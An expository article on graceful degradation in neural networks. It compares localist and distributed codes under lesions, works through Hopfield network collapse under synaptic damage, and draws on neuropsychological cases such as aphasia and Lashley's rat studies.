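# Graceful Degradation and the Effects of Different Kinds of Damage on Neural Networks

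## Networks, damage and the meaning of graceful degradation

Graceful degradation is the gradual decline of a system's performance as damage to it increases, rather than sudden and complete failure. Artificial neural networks often degrade this way. Deleting a few parts of a trained network usually makes it slightly worse at its task, and deleting more makes it worse still. Since the 1980s, many psychologists and computer scientists have taken this as a sign that each item of knowledge in such a network is spread over many parts. That conclusion may not follow, however, and different kinds of damage may have different effects.

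### Units, weights and training

A neural network consists of simple processing elements, called units, and the connections between them. Each unit has an activation, a number that measures how active it is. Each connection has a weight, a positive or negative number that sets how strongly one unit affects another. To find a unit's activation, the computer multiplies the activation of each unit that feeds into it by the weight on the connection, adds the products and passes the sum through a fixed function. One common function turns negative sums into zero. Most networks also give each unit a bias, a constant that determines how much input the unit needs to become active.

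Units usually come in layers. The input layer holds the data, the output layer holds the answer, and any layers in between are called "hidden" layers. Training sets the weights. In the usual procedure, the weights start at small random values. For each example, the computer compares the network's output with the right answer, and a learning rule shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Whatever the network has learned is stored in its weights. A modern language model has billions of weights and a more complex layout, but its elements are the same.

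In 1986 McClelland, Rumelhart and Hinton, in *The Appeal of Parallel Distributed Processing*, gave an example small enough to check by hand. Four input units code the look of an object and four output units code its smell, and every input unit has a connection to every output unit, which makes sixteen weights. There is no hidden layer, and each output is simply the weighted sum of the inputs. The sight of a rose is the pattern (+1, −1, −1, +1) and its smell is (−1, −1, +1, +1). For a grilled steak, the sight is (−1, +1, −1, +1) and the smell is (−1, +1, +1, −1). The learning rule, a descendant of one that the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed in 1949, changes each weight in proportion to the product of the activations at its two ends. Training on the rose alone leaves every weight at +0.25 or −0.25, so that each input unit supplies a quarter of each output. Training on the steak as well adds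 a second set of quarters to the first, with this result:

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 0 | 0 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Output 2 | −0.5 | +0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Output 3 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Output 4 | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |

These weights map the sight of a rose to its smell and the sight of a steak to its smell, and no weight is reserved for just one of these associations.

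### Distributed and localist representation

The simplest way to represent a set of things in a network is to give each thing a unit of its own. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, called this a local representation; "localist" is now the common word, and it also covers codes in which a set of identical copies does the work of the single unit. In a distributed representation each item is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in many items. Here are four items in both codes, with 1 for an active unit and 0 for an inactive one:

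| Item | Localist code, units 1–4 | Distributed code, units 1–4 |
|---|---|---|
| Rose | 1 0 0 0 | 1 1 0 0 |
| Steak | 0 1 0 0 | 0 1 1 0 |
| Lemon | 0 0 1 0 | 0 0 1 1 |
| Soap | 0 0 0 1 | 1 0 0 1 |

If unit 1 fails, the localist code loses the rose but keeps the other three items intact. In the distributed code, the rose and the soap each lose half of their pattern, but all four patterns still differ from one another. If unit 3 then fails too, the localist code also loses the lemon, while steak and soap remain intact. In the distributed code, every item keeps at least part of its pattern, but rose and steak now have the same pattern, and so do lemon and soap.

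There are degrees between localist and distributed networks. Hinton and colleagues found it hard to draw a clean line between them, because in many localist networks activity spreads from one concept's unit to the units of related concepts, so many units end up active there too. The remaining difference is that a localist network has one particular unit that serves as a handle for the concept. "Distributed" also has several senses, a point that LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations* takes from the philosopher Tim van Gelder. A representation is extended if it uses many units for one item, and superposed, to some degree, if the same units or weights serve several items. A hundred identical rose units make an extended representation with no superposition. On this account, resistance to damage comes from extension.

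A network that uses a distributed code can still have specialised regions. Hinton and colleagues expected separate modules for things as different as mental images and sentence structures, with distributed patterns inside each module.

### Lesions, curves and profiles

A lesion is deliberate damage to a trained network, made to observe its effect. Its severity is the amount of damage, normally set by a single parameter such as the share of weights severed, as Guest, Caso and Cooper (2020) noted in *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks*. A degradation curve plots performance against severity, and degradation is graceful when the curve declines without a sudden drop. Most such curves are averages, because severing a tenth of the weights at random can remove a different tenth each time. Experimenters therefore have to repeat the lesion many times at each severity and take the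 mean.

The curve shows how much performance has fallen, and the deficit profile shows which items, tasks or types of error are affected. Two lesions can reduce accuracy equally and still produce different profiles, as the rose and steak network shows. An item counts as correct if all four outputs have the right sign. Adding 1.5 to the weight from input 3 to output 2, which was zero, moves the second output for the steak from +1 to −0.5, so the steak is wrong and the rose is still right. Subtracting 1.5 from the original weight instead moves the second output for the rose from −1 to +0.5, so the rose is wrong and the steak is still right. Accuracy is one item out of two in both cases, but a different item is lost. Severing any single connection in this network leaves both items correct, because two connections drive each output and either can supply the right sign alone.

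Clinicians see the same distinction in people. Guest and colleagues describe four patients with herpes encephalitis who had great difficulty identifying living things, such as a spider or a duck, but generally did better with objects such as an umbrella. Two stroke patients showed the reverse. Neuropsychologists call this pair of opposite deficits a double dissociation, and have often taken it as evidence that the two abilities depend on different parts of the brain.

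Five ways of damaging networks recur in the literature that Guest and colleagues surveyed. Severing connections sets a randomly chosen share of the weights to zero. Removing units silences them, which is the same as severing all their outgoing connections. Weight noise adds random values to the weights, or multiplies the weights by random values, and leaves the change in place. Weight scaling multiplies all the weights by the same factor between zero and one. Activation noise adds random values to the activations of units, usually with new values at each step. Most modellers of brain injury have used one of these methods and implicitly assumed that the choice makes no important difference.

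Ablation is the usual machine learning term for disabling part of a network to measure what it contributes. Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, borrowed the term from biology in a 1974 tutorial on speech recognition. The method has required graceful degradation from the start, because if a system fails completely when it loses any component, ablation can't measure how much each one contributes.

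### From rat brains to the books of 1986

Researchers observed graceful degradation in brains before they built artificial neural networks. In *Basic Neural Mechanisms in Behavior*, the American psychologist Karl Lashley (1930) summarized experiments in which he trained rats on mazes and other tasks and destroyed parts of the cortex either before or after training. Small lesions had no effect or a temporary one. After larger lesions, the loss of memory was, in some of the experiments, proportional to the size of the injury and, within wide limits, independent of its location. This is the principle of mass action. A related principle, equipotentiality, holds that within a broad region of cortex one part can serve as well as another.

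Lashley also found that destroying a cortical area did far more harm than cutting the fibres that supplied it. Long cuts that severed the connections between cortical areas rarely produced any symptom unless they also destroyed a good deal of tissue, and the most capable rat he had studied had such a cut along the whole length of each hemisphere.

He allowed at first that the proportional losses had two possible explanations. The cells specialised for a habit might be scattered widely and uniformly, or there might be no specialised cells. He then added that how quickly injured rats learned some new habits, and how well they later retained them, also depended on the amount of tissue left. He thought this could only mean that "memory is not a function of individual cells" and belongs to the whole mass of tissue. This is an early inference from gradual decline to distributed storage. Its weakest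 step is ruling out scattered specialised cells, since a rat with less cortex would also have fewer of those cells to learn with.

Lashley's 1950 review of his 33 years of work concluded that memories are stored in distributed form within functional areas of the cortex. According to Bruce (2001), in *Fifty years since Lashley's In search of the Engram*, this view took firm root among memory researchers. Later assessments of the evidence are less favourable. Thomas and McClelland (2025) describe data "appearing to show" that performance depended only on the quantity of damage, and McClelland and colleagues, who counted Lashley among their inspirations, thought that he had clearly overstated equipotentiality.

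The phrase "graceful degradation" is a term from fault-tolerant computing, a field that took its name in the mid-1960s. According to the computing dictionary entry for *fail-soft*, a computer is in a state of graceful degradation when it continues to provide a reduced level of service despite a fault. One way to build such a machine is through redundancy, using many identical processors so that losing one only slows the machine. The engineers' usage did not imply that the machine stored its information in a distributed code.

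The two lines met in the two volumes of *Parallel Distributed Processing*, published in 1986, which made the case for connectionism, the study of the mind through networks of simple units. McClelland and colleagues pointed out that their rose and steak network does not need perfect input. With one of the four input values at zero, a network trained on the rose alone still gives every output the right sign, at three quarters of full strength. Removing whole units or random sets of connections has similar effects. Performance therefore "degrades gracefully both under degraded input and under damage". The volumes also compared this to the brain, where no single neuron seems essential to any particular cognitive process and performance within a region deteriorates gradually as more neurons die, with Alzheimer's disease as the example. In a conventional program, by contrast, if one instruction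 fails to work, every process that calls on it fails too.

In the chapter by McClelland and colleagues, however, the passage headed "Graceful degradation" is about imperfect input, not damage. It describes a localist network that stores facts about 27 members of two imaginary gangs, the Jets and the Sharks, and gives each man his own unit. A description with a wrong detail still activates the right man's unit most strongly, unless the error makes the description fit somebody else better.

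Textbooks kept the more general claim. In *Connectionism and the mind* (2002), Bechtel and Abrahamsen listed graceful degradation among the attractions of connectionism. Kim Plunkett's online textbook, also called *Parallel Distributed Processing*, gives the simple rule that more interference with a network's units or connections means more degradation.

### The inference

The connectionists of 1986 argued mainly from distributed representations to gradual decline. They built networks with distributed representations and showed that these networks decline gradually under damage. The inference at issue here, like Lashley's, goes from gradual decline to distributed representations, and it can be wrong even if the connectionists were right. It holds only if gradual decline is rare or absent in networks without distributed representations, and we have already seen two rival explanations for gradual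 decline in Lashley's widely scattered specialized units and the engineers' identical processors.

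## Why distributed networks decline gradually, and when they collapse

The rose and steak network survives the loss of any one connection because two connections drive each output. In larger networks, many more connections drive each output, which gives them more of the same protection. In 1982 the physicist John Hopfield proposed a memory network simple enough to show how much this protection helps and when it fails.

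Every unit in a Hopfield network connects to every other unit, with no layers, so activity circulates. Each unit has a value of +1 or −1, and each update sets that value to the sign of the unit's total input. The network stores patterns as attractors, which are stable patterns of activity that it settles into. If it starts from an incomplete or partly wrong version of a stored pattern, updating usually recovers the full pattern.

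### Signal and noise

The network has N units and stores P patterns, and its load, a, is the ratio P/N. Each pattern is a random list of N values, +1 or −1 with equal probability. To set the weight between two units, Hebb's rule takes the number of patterns in which they agree, subtracts the number in which they disagree, and divides the result by N. Every pattern therefore involves every unit and contributes to every weight, which makes the memory highly distributed.

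When the network is in one of its stored patterns, a unit that should stay at +1 receives input from each of the other units through one connection. In each connection, the trace of the current pattern pushes the unit toward +1 with strength 1/N, and about N such pushes add up to a signal of 1. The traces of the other patterns also push with strength 1/N, but as often toward −1 as toward +1, so these roughly N × P pushes mostly cancel. The sum of n random steps of equal size typically lies about √n steps from zero, so the remainder is typically √(NP)/N, which equals √a. This remainder, called noise or crosstalk, closely follows a normal distribution. The chance that it outweighs the signal and flips the unit is therefore Φ(−1/√a), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.

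Severing a share q of the connections removes the same share of the pushes. The signal falls to 1 − q. The noise falls only to √(a(1 − q)), because it depends on the square root of the number of pushes. The chance of a wrong value in one update becomes

Φ(−√((1 − q)/a)).

With 1,000 units and 50 patterns, the load is 0.05. In the intact network, the signal is about 4.5 times the typical noise, and about 4 units in a million go wrong. With half the connections severed, the signal is 3.2 times the noise and 0.08% of units go wrong. With 80% severed, the ratio is 2 and the error rate is 2.3%. The decline is gradual because the signal starts well above the noise and each unit averages over hundreds of connections. Neither of these requires a distributed code, since many identical copies of a localist unit could also average out damage.

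Adding noise with mean zero and variance v/N to the weights has a similar effect. The signal stays at 1, but the variance of the noise around it rises from a to a + v, so the chance of an error is Φ(−1/√(a + v)). In the example, the random values added at v = 0.05 are typically as large as the weights, but the error rate is again only 0.08%. At v = 0.2 they are typically twice as large as the weights, and the error rate is 2.3%.

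Bhattacharjee and Martin (2025), in *Accuracy and capacity of Modern Hopfield networks with synaptic noise*, derived a general formula that contains both results. They pointed out that weight noise affects recall in the same way as storing more patterns. Random severing does too, because it is equivalent to weight noise with v = aq/(1 − q). For any one unit in the example, losing half the connections is like storing 50 more patterns. Bollé, Busquets Blanco and Verbeiren, in *Multiplicative versus additive noise in multi-state neural networks*, extended the equivalence between severing and weight noise from Hopfield's two-valued units to units with several levels of activity.

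### How small errors become a collapse

These formulas describe a single update from a perfect copy of the pattern. A Hopfield network keeps updating, and each update starts from the state the previous one produced, including any errors.

Errors do harm in two ways. First, a wrong unit pushes all the others the wrong way, so if a share d of the units is wrong, the signal is multiplied by 1 − 2d. This effect alone is not serious, since with 80% of the connections severed, repeatedly applying the formula with the weakened signal gives a steady error rate of about 3%. More seriously, a unit goes wrong because the traces of other patterns push it, so its wrong value fits those patterns better, on balance, than the right value did. The whole state then leans slightly towards those patterns, which strengthens their push at the next update.

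Mimura, Kimoto and Okada, in *Synapse efficiency diverges due to synaptic pruning following over-growth*, give equations for the state in which a damaged Hopfield network settles. The variance of the crosstalk is multiplied by 1/(1 − U)², where U measures how strongly the units respond to a small change in their input. When the margin is wide, U is close to zero because hardly any units are close to switching. As damage narrows the margin, U rises and the crosstalk grows. The extra crosstalk brings more units close to switching, which raises U further. Past a certain amount of damage, no state close to the stored pattern is stable.

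Solving the equations for a load of 0.05 gives the last column of this table:

| Connections severed | Wrong units after one update | Wrong units after settling |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0004% | 0.0004% |
| 50% | 0.08% | 0.09% |
| 70% | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| 75% | 1.3% | 2.6% |
| 80% | 2.3% | Recall fails |

The network collapses at about 77%. Just before that point, about 6% of the units are wrong, and just after it the network no longer recalls the pattern at all. The middle column shows no sign of the approaching collapse.

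The physics literature usually states the limit as a critical load, the largest number of patterns per unit at which recall still works. The standard value for an intact network is 0.138, which later work raised slightly to 0.144. According to Sompolinsky (1988), in *Statistical Mechanics of Neural Networks*, the share of wrong units jumps at this load from a small value to one half, the same as guessing. He attributes the jump to the strong nonlinearity of the units and the abundance of feedback.

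Damage lowers the critical load. The equations of Mimura and colleagues give a critical load of about 0.087 with half the connections severed and 0.046 with 80% severed, so the example network, with a load of 0.05, survives the first lesion but not the second. When very few connections remain, the critical load approaches (2/π)(1 − q), where q is the fraction severed. This formula doesn't work for moderate damage, because with half the connections severed it gives 0.32, more than twice the intact network's critical load.

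*Tolerance versus synaptic noise in dense associative memories* (Agliari and De Marzo, 2020) reports Sompolinsky's calculation that weight noise reduces the critical load to zero when √v is about 0.8. At that noise level, the network cannot retain even a few patterns, although a single update from a perfect copy of a stored pattern would still set about 90% of units correctly.

The table assumes that each lesion cuts a connection in both directions. If lesions cut the two directions independently, some connections become one-way, and a large network may never settle. According to Sompolinsky, its activity wanders chaotically. If the one-way part of the weights is weak enough, the activity stays close to the stored pattern and the network can still recall it approximately.

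An older result seems to point the other way. In *The Devil and the Network*, Biswas and Venkatesh (1990) examined what they called a folk theorem, that damage to components does not substantially affect what a neural network computes. They asked how many patterns a Hopfield network can hold if it must recall each one perfectly in a single update. For 1,000 units, their formula gives about 36 patterns with all connections intact, 19 with half of them and 8 with a fifth. Catastrophic failure occurs only when the share of connections left falls below about log N/N for N units, or roughly seven connections per unit in a network of this size. They concluded that the network degrades gracefully.

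In this result, the storage capacity degrades gracefully. But a particular network holds a fixed number of patterns, and a smooth fall in capacity does not help it once the critical load has dropped below its own load. The two findings are compatible, but only the second concerns the curve an experimenter would see when damaging one trained network.

In a small network, some patterns are likely to fail before others, so recall averaged over many patterns and lesions can decline gradually even if each pattern fails abruptly. Agliari and De Marzo simulated memories that had learned from noisy patterns and found that the transition from recall to failure was sharper in larger networks.

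### Trained networks that break early

A Hopfield network's weights come from a formula, but most networks learn theirs by training on a task, and trained networks vary widely in how much damage they tolerate. *High performance associative memory models and weight dilution* reports experiments on associative memories that had Hopfield's layout but learned by trial and correction, using a rule like that of the perceptron, an early single-layer network. They still performed reasonably well after losing a fairly large share of their weights.

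The networks in Jarne and Laje (2019), *Graceful degradation of recurrent neural networks*, did much worse. They trained ten recurrent networks, which are networks with feedback, each with 50 units and 2,500 connections. The output had to switch to a high value only if pulses arrived on both inputs. After training, they removed connections by setting their weights to zero, from weakest to strongest, and measured the distance between the actual output and the correct one. The output had clearly deteriorated when 14% of the connections were removed, and the networks stopped working correctly at 20%.

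Jarne and Laje removed the weakest connections first, and random severing might well have been harsher, as it is in a Hopfield network. Mimura and colleagues show that when only a small share c of a Hopfield network's connections remains, the critical load is 2|log c| times as high if the weakest were removed first as it is after random severing. With 1% remaining, that is a factor of about nine. Jarne and Laje's networks therefore failed early under damage that ought to have been gentle. Removing only positive weights or only negative ones also disrupted them, as did zeroing one narrow band of weights while leaving the weaker ones in place.

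Jarne and Laje nevertheless call the degradation graceful. The word is defensible because the error grows over a range of severities, but a network that fails with four fifths of its connections still in place tolerates little damage. Feedback is a likely cause. These networks hold their answer by settling into a steady state or a repeating cycle. Which one occurs depends on a few leading eigenvalues of the weight matrix, numbers that determine whether activity dies away, persists or oscillates. Removing many small weights could shift those eigenvalues, although Jarne and Laje did not trace the failures to this. They also did not damage larger networks, so their experiment does not show whether more units would have helped.

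### Spare capacity and training

Engineers have been interested in the question because a fault-tolerant network could run on unreliable hardware. *Fault Tolerance in Distributed Neural Computing* (Kulakov, Zwoliński and Reeve, 2015) reviewed the research and found contradictory results. One study reported that Hopfield networks tolerate losses of up to 40%. Another found that networks with several layers do not always tolerate the loss of units, and a third found that tolerance depends on the training algorithm and even on the network's initial state. Kulakov and colleagues also say that the effects of several faults do not simply add up, so a network may perform adequately up to some number of faults and then fail abruptly.

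One common explanation for the differences is that a network tolerates damage if it has spare capacity, meaning more resources than its problem requires. For example, in a Hopfield network with 1,000 units and 50 patterns, recall fails when about 77% of the connections are gone. The same equations put the limit at about 38% with 100 patterns and about 8% with 130. All three networks are equally distributed, yet the first tolerates about nine times as much damage as the third. If anything, superposition reduces tolerance, because each additional pattern stored in the same weights adds crosstalk.

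Werner von Seelen and Hanspeter Mallot disputed the idea of a reserve. As Kulakov and colleagues summarise their argument, a neural network uses all its resources to balance accuracy against computing time, so redundancy is not the same as reserve capacity. The Hopfield network partly supports this view, since it has no idle connections to replace lost ones. Its spare capacity is the margin between signal and noise, which each severed connection slightly reduces.

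A large network can still be fragile if training makes its output depend on a few connections. Suppose a unit needs a total input of 1 and has 100 active inputs, each with the value 1. One weight of 1 and ninety-nine weights of zero produce this total, and so do a hundred weights of 0.01. Both solutions have zero error, so an ordinary learning rule that only reduces error does not distinguish between them. If each connection then fails independently with a probability of 10%, the average input falls to 0.9 in both cases, but the standard deviation is 0.3 for the single large weight and 0.03 for the hundred small ones. When connections fail at random during training, this variation adds to the error, so reducing the error favours evenly spread weights.

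Work that Kulakov and colleagues cite supports this reasoning. Faults during learning make a network more resilient later because they spread information more evenly over the weights. Without such faults, some connections can become very influential and others almost useless. Another group in their review concluded that a suitable training scheme has to ensure fault tolerance. Dropout, a common training method that turns off a random selection of units at each step, should also help a network tolerate the loss of units, although it is usually used to improve performance on new data. Engineers have also built in tolerance directly, by replicating hidden units, or by deleting the least important units and duplicating the most important ones.

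Adjusting the remaining weights after damage can also slow the decline. *Neural network modeling of memory deterioration in Alzheimer's disease* (Horn, Ruppin and colleagues, 1993) found that multiplying all the remaining weights by a common factor, so that the average input to each unit stayed the same, greatly delayed the loss of memory. This can make a large difference where a unit's input has to reach a fixed threshold, but it would not help Hopfield's original network, because its units respond only to the sign of their input.

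## Does gradual decline show that a representation is distributed?

Some distributed networks collapse when damaged, but gradual decline could still be good evidence for a distributed code if localist networks hardly ever decline that way. This is the strongest form of the inference.

Connectionists in the 1980s had reasons to expect distributed and local representations to degrade differently. According to the first volume of *Parallel Distributed Processing* (1986), there is "no single critical point where performance breaks down" when a brain region is damaged, and performance falls roughly in proportion to the damage. The volume gives a statistical explanation for the brain's reliability, which is that no unit determines the outcome alone and the combined behaviour of many units is stable. Some neuroscientists still list graceful degradation as an advantage of distributed codes over local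 ones.

In *Neuropsychological inference with an interactive brain*, Farah (1994) rejected neuropsychologists' general assumption that the parts of the mind spared by a lesion go on working as before, which she called the locality assumption. She used models in which the parts interact, so that damage to one changes the behaviour of the rest. In such a system, a deficit confined to one ability does not show that the ability had its own component.

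Neither argument bears much on localist networks. The 1986 contrast with conventional programs does not count against them, because their units work in parallel and losing one leaves the others running. *Local representations without the locality assumption* (1994), a commentary on Farah's article, objected that one can give up the locality assumption without accepting distributed representation. Goel, Nichelli and Grafman (1997) thought her treatment of the issues was not rigorous enough for anyone to evaluate her claims.

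### A localist network that declines gradually

A localist network that stores 100 words, with one unit for each, loses 10 words when 10 units are removed. If a share q of the units is removed, accuracy is 1 − q, so it falls in proportion to the damage, with no critical point. This network fits the 1986 description of a damaged brain region better than a Hopfield network does, even though each word depends on a single unit.

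Now give each word k units that do the same job, and suppose that one surviving copy is enough to produce the word. If the lesion hits units at random, the chance that all k copies are gone is q^k, so accuracy is 1 − q^k:

| Units removed | One unit per word | Three copies | Ten copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 99.9% | 100% |
| 30% | 70% | 97% | 100% |
| 50% | 50% | 88% | 99.9% |
| 80% | 20% | 49% | 89% |
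| 90% | 10% | 27% | 65% |

With three copies of each word, the curve starts almost flat and bends smoothly downwards, even though each word works perfectly until it loses its last copy and then fails completely.

A localist network can also fail suddenly. Suppose each word has 100 copies of its unit and needs at least 50 of them, perhaps because their combined signal must cross a threshold. Accuracy then falls from 98% with 40% of the units removed to 3% with 60% removed. Either code can therefore produce gradual decline or sudden failure, depending on how much redundancy the network has and how it combines the remaining signals.

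Plaut and McClelland, who defend distributed representation, accept in *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain* (2010) that most localist theories assume several redundant units for each item, so copies are not just an invention to escape this argument. Roy (2012), in *A theory of the brain*, also says that localist coding does not exclude redundancy. Page (2017), in *Localist models are compatible with information measures, sparseness indices and complementary learning*, recommends copies as a protection against what Coltheart, in *Grandmother cells and the distinction between local and distributed representation*, called "graceless degradation", the complete loss of a familiar face when a single unit dies. Even without copies, though, the loss would be abrupt only for each individual face, and average accuracy over many faces would still fall along a straight line.

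### What averages and scores conceal

Suppose an experimenter removes units from the three-copy network one at a time. Each word fails all at once, when its last copy is removed. The height of the mean curve at any severity is the share of words that still have a copy. On average a word fails when 75% of the units are gone, with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points, and this scatter makes the curve smooth. The mean curve doesn't show whether any single word failed gradually or all at once.

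Averaging over networks has the same effect. Ten networks might each work perfectly until a certain share of their connections is severed, and then fail on every item. If the first fails at 10%, the second at 20%, and so on, their mean accuracy falls by ten points at each step, although none of them degrades gracefully. A mean over many lesions of one network can mislead in the same way if the network fails at a different severity each time.

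To avoid this, experimenters can extend the same lesion step by step and record the result for each item in each network separately. If they instead draw a new random lesion at each severity, a network may fail on a word at 40% damage and get it right at 50%, and the sharp step disappears even from the curve for that single word.

The choice of score can also mislead. In the rose and steak network, severing one of the two connections that drive an output halves the output, and severing the other reduces it to zero. Both cuts reduce the output by the same amount, but a strict score, based only on whether the output has the right sign, changes from correct to wrong only after the second.

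A graded score can make the complete loss of a word look like partial damage. Suppose a localist network loses its only unit for "cat", and the unit for "cap" responds instead. If the experimenter gives credit for each correct sound, the answer "cap" gets two thirds of the marks.

Lambon Ralph (1998), in *Distributed versus Localist Representations*, reasoned that if words have their own units, some people should lose specific words after a brain injury. One patient, JS, had severe difficulty finding words after a head injury, although he had no measurable problem with their meanings. He took two picture-naming tests three times each and tended to fail on the same items. The results fitted a model in which a certain share of words had become consistently unavailable, as expected if their units were gone. But JS could produce these words when given a long enough cue from the beginning of the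 word, or some time after seeing the word in writing. The words were still there but had a very low chance of retrieval, and scoring answers only as right or wrong could not reveal this.

### Localist units and graded errors

Damaged networks and people with brain injuries often give answers close to the right one, such as "dog" for a cat. These errors look like partial knowledge of the item, which is easy to explain with a distributed code. But localist networks can make the same errors, because their units can respond to more than one thing.

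Page's manifesto for localist models, *Connectionist modelling in psychology* (2000), counts a model as localist if it contains localist representations, even if it also contains distributed ones. His 2017 article requires every familiar item of a given kind to have at least one unit that responds to it more strongly than to anything else, though that unit may also respond, more weakly, to similar items. Page gives the example of a cell for his great-aunt, which would respond quite strongly to a picture of his grandmother, who looked like her, but not to one of the wrestler Giant Haystacks. If the grandmother's own cell died, the great-aunt's cell might well become the most active one in response to the grandmother's picture.

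The manifesto was published with commentaries from other researchers, and Page's reply, *Sticking to the manifesto*, maintained that none of them questioned whether a localist approach was viable. Even the modest claim that localist networks are viable weakens the inference from gradual decline to distributed representation, because that inference depends on localist networks being an unlikely source of gradual decline.

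The best-known example of graded errors from localist units is a model of picture naming by the psychologist Gary Dell. *Unification of behavioural, computational and neural accounts of word production errors* describes its three layers: units for features of meaning, one unit for each word, and units for phonemes, the sounds that make up words. Activity spreads from the features to the words until the model selects a word, and then from that word to its phonemes. The connections run in both directions, so the phonemes also influence which word the model selects.

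The number s sets the strength of the connections between features and words, and p sets the strength of those between words and phonemes. Modellers simulate damage by lowering one or both, which is weight scaling applied to the corresponding connections. Lowering s mostly produces wrong words, while lowering p mostly produces non-words. In 1997 Dell and colleagues compared the damaged model's output with the picture naming of 21 people with aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage.

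A simplified version of the first step shows how one unit per word can produce graded errors. Suppose "cat" has ten features and shares three of them with "dog" and none with "fork". The features of a cat then send a total input of 10s to the "cat" unit, 3s to the "dog" unit and nothing to the "fork" unit. If random noise with a standard deviation of 2 affects the difference between any two units, the wrong unit is ahead this often:

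| Strength s | "Dog" ahead of "cat" | "Fork" ahead of "cat" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02% | Almost never |
| 0.5 | 4% | 0.6% |
| 0.25 | 19% | 11% |

The errors increase gradually, and at first they are mostly close to the target. With heavier damage, unrelated words catch up.

This decline is smooth partly because scaling the weights weakens every word a little, whereas removing word units would eliminate some words and leave the others intact. The errors resemble their targets because words share features in the feature layer, which is a distributed representation of the words. But the model also has a unit for each word, so graded errors and near misses do not show that such units are absent.

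Researchers who fit Dell's model to patients also have to decide how to count silence. *Maintenance Versus Transmission Deficits* explains that the model produces only correct answers and five types of error. These are non-words and words related to the target in meaning, in sound, in both or in neither. If a patient says nothing or describes the object instead of naming it, the researchers spread these responses over the five types in proportion to the patient's other errors. Suppose someone names 60 of 100 pictures correctly, gives 10 words related in meaning and 10 non-words, and says nothing for the other 20. The researchers then fit the model to 60 correct answers, 20 words related in meaning and 20 non-words. This keeps accuracy the same, but it counts silences, which a lost word might well produce, as near misses.

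How well a network tolerates damage can depend as much on where the damage falls as on how the network represents information. *Modeling the Mental Lexicon as Part of Long-Term and Working Memory* describes another naming model, which was ablated at different levels in separate simulations. Its performance stayed within the normal range of a children's vocabulary test with up to 30% ablation at the level of concepts, and with up to 70% at the level of the words' sound forms. This is probably because intact information from higher levels can make up for damage at lower ones.

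### The cost of copies

A common reply to the localists is that copies use too many units. The 1986 volume calls the number of units a "real constraint", because even a brain has a limited number of neurons. Distributed codes seem to need far fewer units. Ten units with two possible values can form 1,024 patterns, but ten localist units can represent only ten items, or three if each item has three copies.

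However, a network that used all 1,024 patterns would have no protection against damage, because changing any one unit would turn one item into another. To tolerate errors, a distributed code has to leave most of its possible patterns unused. A Hopfield network with 1,000 units can hold about 138 patterns, while a localist layer of the same size could hold seven copies of each of 142 items. This comparison favours the localist layer because it omits the further units that layer needs to represent what each item consists of, but it shows that a distributed code also gives up capacity to resist damage.

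Estimates for the brain do not settle the question either. Plaut and McClelland cite an estimate by Quian Quiroga and colleagues that each familiar object activates about two in every thousand neurons in the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory. That is around two million neurons, enough for the object's representation to survive much damage under either code. By the same estimate, each neuron responds to between 50 and 150 objects, which seems to favour a distributed code.

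Bowers (2009), in *On the biological plausibility of grandmother cells*, had defended localist coding in the brain on different terms. His criterion is how many things a neuron codes for, even if it also responds to other things. Plaut and McClelland object that he never defines "codes for". They suggest that he is talking about knowledge, which lies in the connections, rather than activity. Both localist and distributed knowledge can produce activity spread over many units.

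Page found a similar problem in a study of monkeys by Abbott, Rolls and Tovee. They recorded from 14 neurons that responded to faces and calculated that the number of faces that could be told apart from the neurons' responses grew exponentially with the number of neurons. They took this as strong evidence of a distributed code. Page got the same pattern from a simulated localist network. It appeared there because each unit's weaker responses to faces other than the one it represents also carry information.

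Removing a unit can show which items depend on it, which recordings of activity cannot. Plaut and McClelland give the example of a reading model with a layer of letter units and a layer of word units. The input "blur" also partly activates the unit for "blue", so activity alone makes the word layer look somewhat distributed. But if the unit for "time" is removed, the model can no longer recognize "time" as a word. The experimenter can see this dependence only by looking at individual items and not just at the average.

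The same model shows why the experimenter has to specify a layer and a set of items. Its letter layer is localist for letters but distributed for words. Removing the unit for an initial "t" weakens the input to every word that begins with "t", while removing the unit for "time" affects mainly one word. Plaut and McClelland think the greatest difficulty for localists is that it is often unclear what should count as one item.

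Localists have evidence from damage too. *Are there lexicons?* discusses tests in which people decide whether a string of letters is a real word or whether a drawing shows a real object. Some supporters of distributed representation have proposed that people make these decisions from patterns of activity in the system for meaning. If so, patients with damage to that system should never perform normally, but many do. This is strong evidence against that proposal but weaker evidence for localist units, because a separate store of word forms could itself use a distributed code.

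### Tests that can tell the codes apart

Better tests look at which items fail, how they fail and whether they fail together. The following predictions assume that the experimenter removes random units from the layer in question:

| What to measure | Localist code | Distributed code |
|---|---|---|
| One item as damage increases | Works until too few copies remain, then fails | Weakens gradually, though the final answer may change suddenly |
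| Different parts of one item | Survive or fail together | Some can fail before others |
| Similar items | Fail independently | Tend to fail together |
| Accuracy after different lesions of equal size | Varies little | Can vary widely, especially near collapse |

They also assume that the remaining units work as before. Farah doubted this for brains, and self-repair in language models violates it.

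#### Loss of single items

The man in *Lexical Anomia* (1995) comes closer to the localist prediction than JS does. He consistently could not produce certain words, mostly less familiar ones, and neither extra time nor cues from their sounds helped. He usually gave no answer or said something about the meaning without attempting the word. *Lexical Anomia* concludes that he had lost specific entries from his store of spoken words.

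A failed cue doesn't prove that a word is lost, because a stronger cue might have worked, as it did for JS. Less familiar words could also be the weakest patterns in a distributed store. For aphasia after a stroke, the prevailing view, according to *Lexical retrieval in fluent and nonfluent aphasia*, is that the words remain but retrieval fails. Researchers have an easier task with an artificial network, because they can strengthen the cue gradually and measure the activity inside the network instead of relying on its final answer.

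#### Partial loss within an item

In the four-unit code for rose, steak, lemon and soap, losing one unit removes half of the rose's pattern. If different units carry different facts about an item, losing one unit can remove some facts and leave others. A localist unit gives access to all the facts about its item, so losing it should make them all unavailable at once.

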